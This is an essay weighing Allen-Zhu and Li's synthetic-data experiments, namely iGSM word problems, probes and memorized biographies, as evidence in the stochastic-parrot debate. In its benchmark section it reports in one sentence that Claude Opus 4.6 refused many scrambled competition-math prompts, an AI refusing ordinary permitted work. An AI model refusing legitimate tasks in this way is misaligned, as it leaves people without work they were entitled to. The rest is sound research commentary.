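# Allen-Zhu and Li's "Physics of Language Models" as evidence in the stochastic-parrot debate

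## The parrot and memorization claims, and why they call for controlled training

In 2023, the computer scientists Zeyuan Allen-Zhu and Yuanzhi Li began Physics of Language Models, a series of papers that studies language models by training small ones from scratch on text generated by a program. Because the researchers wrote the program, they know everything each model was trained on. That gives the series some weight in an older debate over whether language models do anything beyond repeating and recombining what people have written. Critics often call the models "stochastic parrots", where "stochastic" means governed by chance.

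A language model takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Developers first pretrain the model on a large body of text, adjusting its weights, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that it gives more probability to the token that actually came next. Then they usually fine-tune it, or train it further on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions with good answers.

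A pretrained model that nobody has fine-tuned is odd to talk to. The journalist Kelsey Piper tested one, GPT-2 from 2019, for *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, a 2026 column in The Argument. When Piper typed "who was the president in 1880", GPT-2 continued the sentence with invented political history and never gave a name.

A trained model can answer questions using what its weights retained from training or using the text it is reading, which researchers call in-context information. These are different tasks, and the biography experiments concern answers from the weights.

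### Where the parrot claim comes from

Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell coined the phrase "stochastic parrot" in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021). Much of the paper concerns energy use, biased training text and the people they harm, but its best-known passage defines a language model as "a system for haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, guided by probabilities about how the forms combine and "without any reference to meaning".

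That definition contains two claims that need different evidence. The first, about mechanism, is that the model works from surface statistics, that is, from how often words occur together. The second, about meaning, is that the model's words have no connection to the world or to anything it intends to communicate.

As evidence for the mechanism, Bender and colleagues relied on experiments in which scores fell after researchers removed accidental clues from a test. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020), an earlier paper on natural language understanding (NLU) behind much of the 2021 argument, describes two such experiments on BERT, an early Google language model. BERT had done surprisingly well on a test of argument comprehension. Timothy Niven and Hung-Yu Kao added items that negated one piece of the original, so that telltale words no longer pointed to the right answer, and BERT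 dropped to chance. Tom McCoy and co-workers built sentence pairs on which word overlap was misleading, and BERT scored well below chance. These results are good evidence about BERT on those tests, but how far they apply to other models and other training data is an empirical question.

The part about meaning rests on an argument from definition. Bender and Koller define meaning as a relation $M \subseteq E \times I$ that pairs each expression $e$ with the communicative intents $i$ it can be used to evoke. Understanding is recovering $i$ from $e$. A system trained only to predict strings receives expressions but never intents, so it cannot learn the pairing from any amount of text. They illustrate this with an octopus that taps the telegraph cable between two stranded English speakers. It learns the statistics of their messages well enough to impersonate one of them in small talk, but it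 does not know what a stick is when the other asks for advice on fighting off a bear with a couple of sticks.

People often confuse the parrot claim with the simpler memorization claim, which is that a model's correct answers are recalled training text, or stored templates with new words and numbers filled in. A parrot in the 2021 sense can produce sentences that nobody has written, because it stitches together pieces of its training text. Bender and colleagues list memorized training data as a separate risk, because someone could extract private information from a model. Bender came closer to the memorization claim in a 2023 TIME profile, saying that nobody can expect a machine-learning system to "learn stuff that's not in its training data". Whether that is true depends on what "stuff" includes. No model can learn an arbitrary fact that appears nowhere in its data, but it might learn a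 method from worked examples that never state the method.

### What each claim would look like in an experiment

If the memorization claim is right, a model should do well on problems whose solution pattern it has stored and be reduced to guessing on patterns absent from training. The mechanism part of the parrot claim allows for some novelty. It is weakened if a model keeps succeeding after researchers remove the surface cues. It is also weakened if the model's internal states track the situation a text describes, because Bender and colleagues deny that its output rests on "any model of the world".

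Researchers look for such states with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to test whether they encode a given piece of information. Reading the model's own explanations is a poor substitute. Many models write intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, but *Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Tayyar Madabushi, Torgbi and Bonial, 2025) cites work in which models wrote faulty steps and still reached the right answer.

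The part about meaning is harder to make precise, but Bender and Koller did once draw a prediction from it. They had GPT-2 complete "Three plus five equals", got seven, six, ten and five among the replies, and wrote that the problem was beyond GPT-2 and, they would argue, "any pure LM". That prediction was wrong, and Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues describe a model with no fine-tuning solving a harder problem. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", it continues with 12, following the examples, in which each answer is one more than the sum.

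Still, the failed forecast does not refute the 2021 paper's claim that language models lack communicative intent. The paper bases that claim on the training data, which never included sharing thoughts with a listener, and no test score can change how a model was trained. Even if a model got every item right, Bender and colleagues could still deny that it means anything. Accuracy scores therefore bear on the memorization claim and on the mechanism part of the parrot claim, but they cannot test the part about meaning, which depends on whether one accepts the definition.

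### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Bender's position has not softened. Writing in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) denies that the term "artificial intelligence" refers to any coherent set of existing or near-future technologies. In lecture slides from February 2026, Bender also attacks comparisons between language models and people, including the suggestion that a model without senses is like a Deafblind person. Mitchell takes a narrower view, writing in 2026 that the parrot label does not extend to the larger AI systems that developers build around language models.

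Journalists have brought the claim about mechanism to a wider public. In a June 2025 article in The Atlantic, Tyler Austin Harper wrote that models produce text "not by thinking but by making statistically informed guesses" about the next word. Piper replies that this describes pretraining, and that later training pushes a model toward following instructions and giving answers its developers approve of. As evidence of what models do, Piper describes how Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, read a screenshot of a crash in a video game Piper was modifying, identified the cause and fixed it.

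The point about training is weaker than it looks, because a fine-tuned model still generates one token at a time from a probability distribution and so is still literally a "next-token predictor". That description doesn't specify how the model arrives at its probabilities, and the repaired game is some evidence about that.

Part of the quarrel is over what the phrase covers. People use it to assert that:

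- models are elaborate Markov chains, which pick each word from tallies of what followed the last few;
- they lack the internal operations that make up reasoning;
- their skill is a by-product of optimization and will collapse on unfamiliar input;
- fixed weights prevent them from revising a belief;
- nobody can hold them to their word;
- they have no goals of their own;
- they lack consciousness.

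An experiment can show whether a model's skill collapses on unfamiliar input, but not whether society should hold the model accountable for what it writes. Someone who loses the argument about skill can switch to arguing about accountability without noticing the change of subject.

Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues take a position between the two sides, which they call context-directed extrapolation. In their view, a model extends patterns from its training data, and the prompt determines which patterns it extends. They cite experiments with random tokens. If a prompt contains A followed by B, and later A again, models reliably supply B, even though they could not have memorized the pairing. But this ability weakens when the tokens are rare in the pretraining data, so it still depends on that data.

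They also argue that the 8 + 3 example refutes the parrot claim, because 11 is the most likely token after "8 + 3". But a language model conditions on the whole prompt, and after those two examples 12 may well be the most likely token. The example refutes only a parrot that predicts from just the last few words, and Bender and colleagues had already noted that current models use much longer stretches of text.

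Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues hold that language models can classify and compare but cannot apply a generalization to new material without guidance. Part of their evidence is a block-stacking test on which GPT-4, a 2023 model, solved 35.6% of the planning problems, but at most 2% after researchers replaced the familiar words with unrelated ones. The test showed a real weakness in GPT-4, but the claim has held up poorly as a limit on language models in general. It is hard to reconcile with an assistant that diagnoses crashes in someone's half-modified game.

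### From parrots to AI risk

The parrot claim also appears in arguments about the dangers of advanced AI. Piper, a critic describing opponents' views, remarks that the claim, if true, would be grounds to "breezily dismiss" warnings about AIs that act against human interests. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues make a similar inference themselves, from a milder view of what models do. They argue that because models only extrapolate as the prompt directs, "fears of uncontrollable emergence of agency are allayed".

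The inference also assumes that a system must understand, or reason much as people do, before it can do serious harm or pursue something its users did not ask for. Bender and colleagues can't hold that assumption about harm, since much of their paper catalogues harms from systems that, in their view, understand nothing, including the use of cheaply produced text for extremist recruitment. The assumption isn't obviously true in more dramatic cases either. A program that recombines text about sabotage and has access to a company's servers can do damage whether or not it means anything by that text. Tayyar Madabushi and colleagues don't call all future AI harmless, and they say their work doesn't cover agentic AI, which carries out tasks on its own and is what the warnings are mostly about.

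### Why tests on internet-trained models are hard to read

Testing a large model does not easily settle these claims, because its training data may contain the test questions. Researchers call this overlap contamination. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.1, give the example of a question about Abraham Lincoln's birthplace. A model that answers it may have extracted the fact from a biography, or its training data may have included the same question and answer. Allen-Zhu and Li add that filtering out the question and retraining would not solve the problem, because the data might still contain a question about where Lincoln grew up, a more complex version in French, or an ungrammatical one.

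Arithmetic has the same problem. *Physics of Language Models*, Part 2.1 (Ye, Xu and colleagues, 2024) discusses GSM8K, a widely used set of grade-school word problems. Even if the exact test items never leaked, a model's training data may include the same problems with different numbers. A correct answer then doesn't show whether the model learned a method or stored a template.

One way around this is to ask about familiar things in an unfamiliar form. In *The Stochastic Parrot on LLM's Shoulder*, Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested understanding of physical concepts with grids that depict a phenomenon abstractly, so that a memorized textbook sentence would be of little use. GPT-4o, o1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking trailed people by about 40%, although they described and recognized the same concepts well in ordinary language. Yu and colleagues conclude that the parrot phenomenon is real.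 They also checked whether the unfamiliar format caused the gap, and found that examples in the prompt and fine-tuning on similar grids helped little.

We would expect a gap between words and grids if the models relied on surface statistics. But reading an abstract picture off a grid may be a separate skill from understanding physics, and a little practice with the format may not teach it. The test also doesn't show what the models were trained on, so we can only guess at the cause of the gap. The models date from around 2024, and the 40% figure shouldn't be assumed to hold for current ones.

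### The series and its method

Allen-Zhu and Li take the other approach and avoid internet-trained models altogether. Part 3.1, on storing and retrieving facts, dates from September 2023, and its companion paper, Part 3.2, covers what a model can do with the facts it has stored. Part 2.1, on arithmetic, came out in July 2024 and is by Tian Ye, Zicheng Xu, Li and Allen-Zhu, so calling the whole series Allen-Zhu and Li's is shorthand.

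The studies follow much the same procedure. The researchers write a program that generates text with a known structure, either word problems with worked solutions or short biographies of 100,000 invented people. They train a model on this text from scratch, mostly using the design of GPT-2 with a newer way of encoding word order. The smallest version has 124 million weights, which is tiny by present standards. They then run an out-of-distribution test, which uses cases that differ in a stated way from everything in the training data. For the biographies, they train the model on questions about half of the people and test it on questions about the other half, so the test questions can't have appeared in training. For the word problems, they withhold whole solution patterns from training. Finally, they use probes to find what the model encodes and where.

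This control makes the results harder to generalize. Bender and Koller had warned in 2020 that nobody should assume the language in artificial tasks resembles natural language, and Ye and colleagues decline to claim that their findings carry over directly to models like GPT-4. The problem is smaller for successes than for failures. One clean case of a small model solving problems whose pattern it never saw, as happened with the word problems, is enough to show that next-token training can produce that skill. A failure might reflect the size of the model or the make-up of the data, so the researchers have to vary both before they can conclude much from it.

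Ye and colleagues ask whether models "simply memorize templates", and Allen-Zhu and Li ask whether models answer questions because they were trained on similar ones, which they call cheating. Both questions concern the memorization claim, and neither paper's introduction mentions parrots. Using the answers against the parrot claim requires a further inference, which applies only to the part of that claim about mechanism.

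## The word-problem experiment: solving patterns never seen in training

Ye and colleagues tested whether a model can solve problems whose solution pattern it has never seen. They wrote a program, iGSM, that generates unlimited grade-school word problems, and trained GPT-2-sized models only on its output.

### How iGSM builds a problem

Each problem uses one of four hierarchies, each with four layers of about a hundred items. One hierarchy runs from schools to classrooms to backpacks to stationery, another from zoos to enclosures to animals to bones. The program picks a few items from neighbouring layers and sets which can contain which. Each link has a quantity, such as the number of school daypacks in each dance studio. Totals, such as the number of backpacks in a whole school, follow from the links, but the problem text doesn't include instructions for computing them. To compute that total,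 a model must have learned from other problems that a school daypack is a kind of backpack.

Next the program draws a dependency graph, a diagram of which quantities are needed to compute which others. The graph has no loops, and each stated quantity depends on at most four things, one of which may be a random number. The program writes one sentence per stated quantity, shuffles the sentences and adds a question. All arithmetic is modulo 23, meaning only the remainder after division by 23 counts, so 17 + 13 = 7. This keeps the numbers small, so a wrong answer is unlikely to come from a multiplication error.

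The easy example in the paper has six sentences in the style of "The number of each Dance Studio's School Daypack equals 17", and asks how many backpacks Central High has. The solution goes like this:

1. Each dance studio has 17 school daypacks (given).
2. Each film studio has 13 messenger backpacks (given).
3. Central High has as many film studios as those two numbers together: 17 + 13 = 30, which becomes 7.
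4. Each film studio has 12 more school daypacks than the sum of its messenger backpacks and Central High's film studios: 12 + (13 + 7) = 32, which becomes 9.
5. Each film studio therefore has 9 + 13 = 22 backpacks of both kinds.
6. Central High has 7 film studios with 22 backpacks each: 7 × 22 = 154, which becomes 16.

The problem mentions the totals in steps 5 and 6 but gives no instructions for computing them. Two of the six sentences, about the studios at a different school, are irrelevant, and the solutions in the training data always omit such quantities. Ye and colleagues count the solution as seven operations, since step 4 takes two additions. Their harder example has 26 sentences and takes 21 operations.

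### Keeping stored solutions out of the test

The first safeguard ensures that no solution template appears in both training and testing. To extract the template from a worked solution, the program replaces every number with 0, relabels the letters in order of appearance and replaces each name with its type (stated quantity or total). It then computes a hash of the template, an arbitrary-looking number that is always the same for a given template, and takes it modulo 23. Problems with a value below 17 go into training, and the rest are kept for testing.

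The second safeguard is the length of the reasoning. A model trained on problems of up to 21 operations is tested on problems that need 28 to 32. Ye and colleagues kept the test texts about as long as the training texts, so the test problems require more steps without requiring the model to read more text.

They also emphasize that problems with 21 operations have at least 90 trillion templates, far more than the model has weights, so it could not have stored them all. But storing common templates would be enough if the test used them too, and short problems don't have many templates. The count is also a rough estimate (Ye and colleagues put it at over 15 trillion in their conference slides). The hash split is much better evidence, because the template of a test problem was never in the training data, so storing training templates would not help.

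Hashing assigns similar templates to the training and test sets at random, so a test template may still differ from a training template by a single step. A model could then solve the problem by piecing together familiar steps, which is roughly what "stochastic parrot" meant in 2021. Success on longer problems doesn't rule this out, because each of their steps is also of a familiar kind. How the model chooses its steps is better evidence.

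### What the trained models could do

A program checked every line of each solution as well as the final answer. For the model trained on up to 21 operations, with the question at the end, the share of fully correct solutions was:

| Operations needed | 21 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully correct | 99.4% | 94.4% | 92.0% | 90.6% | 86.8% | 82.8% |

Each figure comes from 4,096 problems. A model trained on up to 15 operations fell faster, from 99.1% at 15 to 76.8% at 23.

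These scores are hard to explain by recall of whole solutions, but they don't show that the model's method works equally well at any length. If the model made errors at a constant rate per operation, its 99.4% accuracy at 21 operations would imply about 99% at 32, not the 82.8% it scored.

The model's correct solutions also contained almost no unneeded steps, with an average that rounds to zero in nearly every standard test. Ye and colleagues then made the task less familiar by generating a problem and replacing its question with one about another quantity. Even when these problems required 32 operations, correct solutions had only about 0.66 unneeded operations on average.

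The piecing-together explanation does not easily account for this result. At the start of a problem, several quantities are usually ready to compute, and a sentence computing any of them would look like ordinary training text. To pick only the useful ones, the model has to trace the dependencies back from the question through the shuffled sentences, a search that never appears in the training solutions.

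### What the probes found

Ye and colleagues used probes to look for the search inside the model. They cut the text off at a chosen point, appended the name of a quantity, and trained a linear classifier to answer a question about that quantity from the last layer's activations. They froze the model's weights, except for a small adjustment to the input layer to handle the changed format. As a control, they ran the same procedure on a network with random weights, which did much worse.

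After the question but before the first solution step, the probe identified which quantities the answer required with 99.6% accuracy on 21-operation problems and 95.5% on 32-operation ones. So the model encodes something close to a full list of these quantities before it writes anything.

Another probe tested, before the model had seen any question, whether one quantity depends on another, directly or through others. It was about 99% accurate, but always answering "no dependency" would score 83% because most pairs are unrelated. More convincingly, in the harder dataset the probe was right on over 99% of pairs with a dependency and at least 98.5% of those without one.

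The probes' errors also tend to coincide with the model's. When a correct solution to a swapped-question problem of the harder kind included an unneeded quantity, the probe had wrongly marked that quantity as needed in roughly four out of five cases. The link is weaker for wrong solutions. Ye and colleagues checked whether a probe had marked the first quantity that the model tried to compute too early as ready. On long problems of the harder kind, the probe had correctly marked it as not ready about 60% of the time. That is far below its usual 99%, but it means the probe did not detect most of these mistakes.

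A probe can show that information is present in the activations, but not that the model uses it. The model might encode a list of needed quantities but determine its steps in some other way, and both could go wrong on the same confusing problems. Testing for cause would require changing the encoded list and seeing whether the solution changes. Ye and colleagues compared probe results with outputs but did not run this test.

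Their experiments with the shape of the network give some indirect support. In the best of two training runs and two ways of generating text, a wide model with only 4 layers solved 27.3% of the 32-operation problems, while a 20-layer model about half its size solved 87.4%. If success came from storage, we would expect total size to matter most, as it does for stored facts elsewhere in the series. In the 20-layer model, probes on the early layers were accurate for quantities close to the question, and those further away became readable only in deeper layers, as we would expect if the network traces dependencies back in stages. Ye and colleagues add that a single layer may handle more than one stage, and that a model that writes out its backward search needs less depth.

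In Part 1 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li report a similar finding about grammar. They trained GPT-style models on artificial languages whose sentences run to hundreds of tokens and are locally ambiguous, so parsing one takes dynamic programming, which combines the solutions of many overlapping subproblems. The models learned these languages accurately, which they could not have done just by counting neighbouring words.

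### Davis's critique

Within days of the paper's release, the computer scientist Ernest Davis published a critical review, *An Ill-Designed Study of Math Word Problems in Large Language Models* (2024). He calls the problems gibberish and says they have almost nothing in common with real word problems. Their sentences all follow one pattern. A GSM8K problem, by contrast, might involve cows that give milk and people who sell it, and the reader has to know that selling milk leaves less of it. The use of arithmetic modulo 23 removes any remaining connection to the real world, since seven children with 20 cookies each would have two cookies between them.

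Davis is right about all of this and about the count of templates. The billions and trillions of templates, spread over 15 or 21 operations, come to only about four choices per step (Davis gives 3.9, but it is closer to 4.5). That is very little variety compared with ordinary English.

Davis's objection to the out-of-distribution test is less successful. Davis says the test problems differ from the training problems only in length, and compares this to training a classifier to tell cats from toasters and then being impressed that it can tell dogs from blenders. This overlooks the hash split, which keeps every test template out of training, whatever its length. The test is admittedly limited to a very narrow range of problems, but a model that had only memorized templates should have failed on new ones even within that range, and this model solved them.

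Davis accepts the shortest-solution result without reservation and finds it "rather interesting". Davis then treats the result of the probe for needed quantities as a mere consequence, arguing that the model couldn't reliably give the shortest solution without working out all of it first. That seems too quick, because a model could work out at each step what to compute next without ever representing the full list. The probe therefore adds evidence about when the model determines which quantities it needs.

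Davis's objection to the other probe is stronger. Ye and colleagues present the encoding of unneeded dependencies as a skill beyond what the training data required. But they trained the model to predict every token, including those of the problem itself, and Davis thinks dependencies probably help with that. They could help because the graph has no loops, so the dependencies limit what the next sentence can say. The finding is still evidence that next-token training can produce a representation of a problem's structure, but it is weak evidence for the "preliminary signal" of general intelligence that Ye and colleagues suggest.

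Davis's last complaint is that the system isn't a language model, because it has a vocabulary of only a few hundred words and half a dozen sentence types. That is reasonable by the ordinary use of the term. Yet Davis grants that a large language model might be able to do whatever this system can. Much of the dispute is then about the paper's title. Davis writes that a paper about transformers and arithmetic constraints modulo 23 would not have provoked the review.

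Ye and colleagues anticipate part of the criticism. They say that they left out common sense to isolate reasoning about dependencies, and that their conclusions would hold with arithmetic modulo 2003 instead of 23. They concede that iGSM may look nothing like the data used to train current models, but reply that future models will probably train on synthetic mathematics. They also point out that GPT-4o made some of the same mistakes as their model, computing unneeded quantities or trying to compute quantities too early. Even with five worked examples and easier arithmetic modulo 5, GPT-4o was close to guessing on problems that needed 11 or more operations. The shared mistakes suggest that the two models may work in similar ways, but many different procedures could produce them.

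Allen-Zhu argues in Part 4.1 of the series (2025) that noise often dominates comparisons between models trained on ordinary text at a scale universities can afford, while synthetic tasks isolate one ability at a time. This is a good reason to run small controlled experiments in general, but it doesn't show which results carry over to larger models.

Peer review does little to settle the matter. The version that appeared at ICLR 2025, a leading machine-learning conference, is an extended abstract that omits the details of the probes and the depth experiments, though it states that the full paper was reviewed.

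### Do deployed models work this way?

The experiment shows that a transformer can learn to solve problems whose templates were not in its training data. To study the separate question of whether deployed models do this, researchers have mostly altered GSM8K problems and measured how the scores changed.

In the best-known attempt, *GSM-Symbolic* (2024), Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models did worse on the new versions than on the originals, which hints that the originals had leaked into training, though the drop for GPT-4o was negligible. Adding irrelevant remarks lowered scores far more. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and five of Sunday's are a bit smaller than average. OpenAI's o1-mini wrongly subtracted those five from the total. One small model's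 accuracy fell by over 65% on such problems, and Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that models imitate reasoning steps from their training data.

Testing a model on familiar problems with new numbers can only expose fairly literal recall, because a model that had memorized the solution template would still pass. iGSM's hash split avoids this by keeping the test templates out of the training data, but nobody can apply it afterwards to a model trained on the internet.

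Later models do better on these tests, but their scores still drop. All the models in *MathRobust-LV* (2025) scored lower on GSM-Symbolic than on the original problems. In *GSM-SEM*, Singh, Tu and colleagues (2026) measured an average drop of 2.4 percentage points across 14 model configurations. GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort dropped 1.3 points and Gemini 2.5 Pro dropped 0.9. They also rewrote the stories while keeping the calculation, so that a spreading plague might become a spreading rumour. This lowered scores by 4 points on average, and by 8.3 when combined with GSM-Symbolic's changes.

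Those larger losses probably overstate the weakness. Singh and colleagues filtered out many of the variants on which three older models agreed, which favours harder items, and some rewrites add work, for example by giving a percentage where the original gave a number. But they also found what looks like plain recall, when models still gave the original problem's answer to some faulty variants in which the numbers had changed by accident.

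Irrelevant remarks mislead language models less than they used to. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied graded changes to the same 100 problems that GSM-Symbolic uses, and only GPT-4o-mini collapsed under distracting context. However, *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) lists altered competition problems on which frontier models fail. These are chosen examples, so they give little indication of how often such failures occur.

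*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tests reliance on surface form by scrambling the text of problems from AIME, a hard American school competition. Some prompts reversed words, while others wove two problems together or wrote one in a zigzag across a grid. Each prompt explained how to undo the scrambling. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro still did well, while Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the prompts. Among models with downloadable weights, average accuracy fell by up to 54%. A model that depended on familiar strings of words should have failed badly, so the two successes count against the parrot claim about mechanism. They are weaker evidence against memorization, because the unscrambled text is a published problem from 2024 or 2025.

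Original mathematics avoids that difficulty. When an AI system proves a theorem nobody had proved before, it had no stored solution to draw on, so the memorization claim fails at least in that case. A critic can still say the system recombined known techniques, but human mathematicians do that too, and choosing the right combination is most of the work of finding a proof.

These results don't confirm that deployed models work like the small ones trained on iGSM. Deployed models write long chains of thought in which they can abandon one approach and try another, so they may not need to work out which quantities are required before the first step. Either procedure could solve a new problem, so to tell them apart, someone would have to examine a deployed model's activations while it works. Ye and colleagues had no such access to GPT-4.

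## The biography experiment: facts memorized but not retrievable

A model usually has to find the answer to a question about where someone was born in its weights, whereas an iGSM problem contains every number its solution needs. In Part 3.1 of the series, Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can memorize a biography almost perfectly and still be unable to answer simple questions about the person.

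### The invented people

The dataset describes 100,000 people, each with a unique name and six attributes: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. A program draws the first five at random and independently, so a person's university doesn't predict their employer. The work city is the location of the employer's headquarters. The program then writes one sentence per attribute, choosing from about 50 templates for each.

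One of these people is Anya Briar Forger. Her biography covers her birth on October 2, 1996, her early years in Princeton, New Jersey, her teachers at MIT, her focus on Communications, her job at Meta Platforms and her work in Menlo Park, California, in that order. Only the first sentence names her, and the rest begin with "She". In the basic version of the dataset, each person has one biography, and all the biographies cover the attributes in the same order.

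Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained models on all the biographies and then fine-tuned them on questions about half of the people, such as "Which company did Anya Briar Forger work for?" They tested the models on the same six questions about the other half and counted only exact matches as correct. To answer correctly, a model had to apply the question format it had learned from the first half to facts from the other half's biographies.

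### Reciting without answering

The pretrained model predicted the first token of each attribute in the biographies with over 99% accuracy. After fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it answered nearly all of those questions correctly, but its accuracy on questions about the other half averaged 9.7%.

Even the 9.7% figure overstates the model's ability to retrieve facts. The model scored 33% on birth dates, which accounts for 5.5 of the 9.7 points, and the birth date always comes right after the name in the biographies. On work cities, always answering "New York" would score 13.7%.

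A bigger model still failed, even with 682 million weights, nearly 7,000 for every person in the dataset, and 1,350 passes through the biographies. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried a fine-tuning method that freezes the pretrained weights and trains a small addition to them. Accuracy barely improved, so the model hadn't failed simply because fine-tuning erased the facts.

What did help was knowledge augmentation, or giving the same facts several times in different words or a different order. The model and the training settings stayed the same in each of these runs:

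| Biographies per person | Accuracy on the other half |
|---|---|
| One, in the standard order | 9.7% |
| One, in a random order | 4.4% |
| Five wordings, in the standard order | 41% |
| The same six sentences in five random orders | 70% |
| Five wordings, each in a random order | 96.6% |

Reordering the same sentences helped more than rewording them. A single random order made things worse, probably because the birth date no longer followed the name for most people.

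Mixed training, which puts questions about half of the people into pretraining alongside everyone's biographies, also works. It reached 86.6% with only one biography per person, and 77.7% on more natural biographies written by Meta's Llama language models. *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally* (2025) reports a similar run on this kind of data, in which models scored about 80% on questions absent from training. That score uses a looser measure, which gives credit for overlapping words.

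The model learned in an odd order, though, first picking up facts from the questions, then connecting them to the same people's biographies, and only later extending this to everyone else. Allen-Zhu and Li compare it to a student who studies from past exam papers. Questions also made up 80% of the training text, far more than in ordinary pretraining.

### Where the model keeps a fact

To find out why augmentation matters, Allen-Zhu and Li ran probes at six points in each biography, just before each attribute appears. In the model trained on single biographies, the probe for the employer was right about 2% of the time, close to guessing, until the word before the employer's name, when accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had in effect learned that someone born on October 2, 1996, who grew up in Princeton and studied Communications at MIT, works for Meta, but not that Anya does. A question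 gives only her name, without the sentences that would lead the model to the answer.

In the model trained on five reworded and reshuffled biographies of each person, the probes could identify all six attributes almost perfectly before any of them appeared. This makes sense because shuffling changes which words come before a fact, and only the name is always among them. The accuracy of another probe, given only a person's name, closely tracked how well each model answered questions.

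As with the word problems, a probe doesn't show what information a model uses. But here Allen-Zhu and Li changed the training data, and the probe results and the model's answers changed together.

Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, repeated the test with 10,000 invented people and three models of 2.8 to 4 billion weights, already pretrained on ordinary text. Training on biographies and questions together beat training on biographies first and questions afterwards by over 38 percentage points. They then trained a probe on the models' activations for questions and also applied it to their activations for biographies. In the model trained in two stages, the probe recovered many facts from the biography text that it couldn't recover from the questions, so the model had stored these facts but didn't retrieve them when asked.

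In Part 3.1, augmenting some people's biographies surprisingly helped the model answer questions about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people, called celebrities, with five varied biographies each. The original people kept one biography each, with its sentences in random order. After the model was fine-tuned only on questions about the celebrities, its accuracy on the original group rose from 4.4% to 86.8%. With the Llama-written biographies, it rose from 10.0% to 76.3%.

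The gain was smaller when the two groups' biographies had different formats. Replacing the celebrities' biographies with text from Wikipedia and books didn't help. The model seems to learn a general way of storing biographies, which it applies to people it has read about in only one version, but it doesn't learn this from every kind of text.

### How much a model can store

The failure had nothing to do with a lack of space. In Part 3.3, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how much models can store and arrived at about 2 bits per weight. They counted only the names and the attribute values, not the wording around them. For a model with $P$ weights trained on $N$ people, they define the capacity ratio as

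$$R = \frac{N}{P}\left(\log_2 N_0 + \log_2 S_0 - \frac{p_1 + p_2}{\ln 2}\right)$$

Here $N_0$ is the number of possible names (160 million) and $S_0$ is the number of possible combinations of attributes. The losses $p_1$ and $p_2$ measure how badly the model predicts names and attribute values, and dividing them by $\ln 2$ converts them to bits. When the model predicts every attribute value perfectly, $p_2$ is zero and each person contributes $\log_2 S_0$, or about 47.6 bits. This count includes the pronoun and every attribute except the work city, which the employer determines.

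With 100,000 people, each name adds roughly another 11 bits, for a total of just under 6 million bits. The 124-million-weight model in Part 3.1 could store about forty times that at 2 bits per weight.

Models store 2 bits per weight after about 1,000 exposures to each fact, but only 1 bit per weight after 100 exposures. When seven-eighths of the training tokens were junk, capacity for useful facts seen 100 times fell by a factor of 20, but marking the useful text with a special token reduced the loss to a factor of 2.

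Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, later estimated a somewhat higher capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight, using random data instead of facts in sentences. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) combines the two figures into a range of 2 to 4 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li say the 2 bits per parameter are "flexibly extractable", but this depends on training text that states each fact in varied ways. Models trained on one fixed biography per person stored nearly as much by this measure, but could use almost none of it to answer questions.

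### Is the need for variety a defect?

The model trained on one biography per person is close to what the memorization claim describes. It can recite Anya's biography but can't answer a question about where she worked. The augmented model is much harder to describe that way, because it answers questions it had never been asked about the people in the biographies.

A defender of the claim could reply that the model learned a question-and-answer template from half of the people, then filled in new names and values. That accounts for the format, but to fill in "Meta Platforms", the model has to find Anya's employer from her name alone, having only read it in sentences of a different form. This rules out recall of whole passages but not recall of facts, since every answer was in the training data. Looking up an employer is also much simpler than reasoning.

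The model's need for varied wording looks less like a defect when we consider that it started with random weights. A person can read once that Anya works for Meta and then say so when asked, but they already know how to read a biography. If every biography has the same order, next-token prediction doesn't favor linking a fact to the name over linking it to the rest of the preceding text, whereas with varied wording it does. The celebrity result also suggests that a model doesn't need several versions of every fact, provided it has seen enough variety in similar text.

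If that is right, a model already trained on a language should need less help. Wu, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, found that this is sometimes true. They had eight pretrained models, with 1 to 14 billion weights, memorize invented facts, each written as a name, a meaningless token and the answer. They then briefly fine-tuned each model on a few of the facts, rephrased as ordinary questions. In their main test, a small model fine-tuned on 50 facts with a single phrasing reached 76% accuracy on facts left out of the fine-tuning, and more thorough memorization improved this result.

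This seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues, whose pretrained models did badly after two-stage training. Differences in the text may explain why. Wu and colleagues' facts come directly after the name and the token, much as Anya's birth date follows her name, so the model has no other text to rely on. Zhang and colleagues used biographies of six sentences in a fixed order. Rote learning may therefore do little harm as long as the model learns the fact next to the name.

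### Rare facts and larger models

The web repeats well-known facts in many forms, but a minor official's birthplace may appear on only one page and a few copies of it. If Part 3.1's findings apply to large models, those models should have stored many such facts without being able to retrieve them.

Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) found a very similar result in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the passage leading up to it, and as known if the model could answer four questions about it without that passage. Leading models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall 26–34% when they had to answer immediately.

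Part of that shortfall comes from questions that reverse the order of the original text. Even without those, GPT-5 missed about 17% of the facts it had stored.

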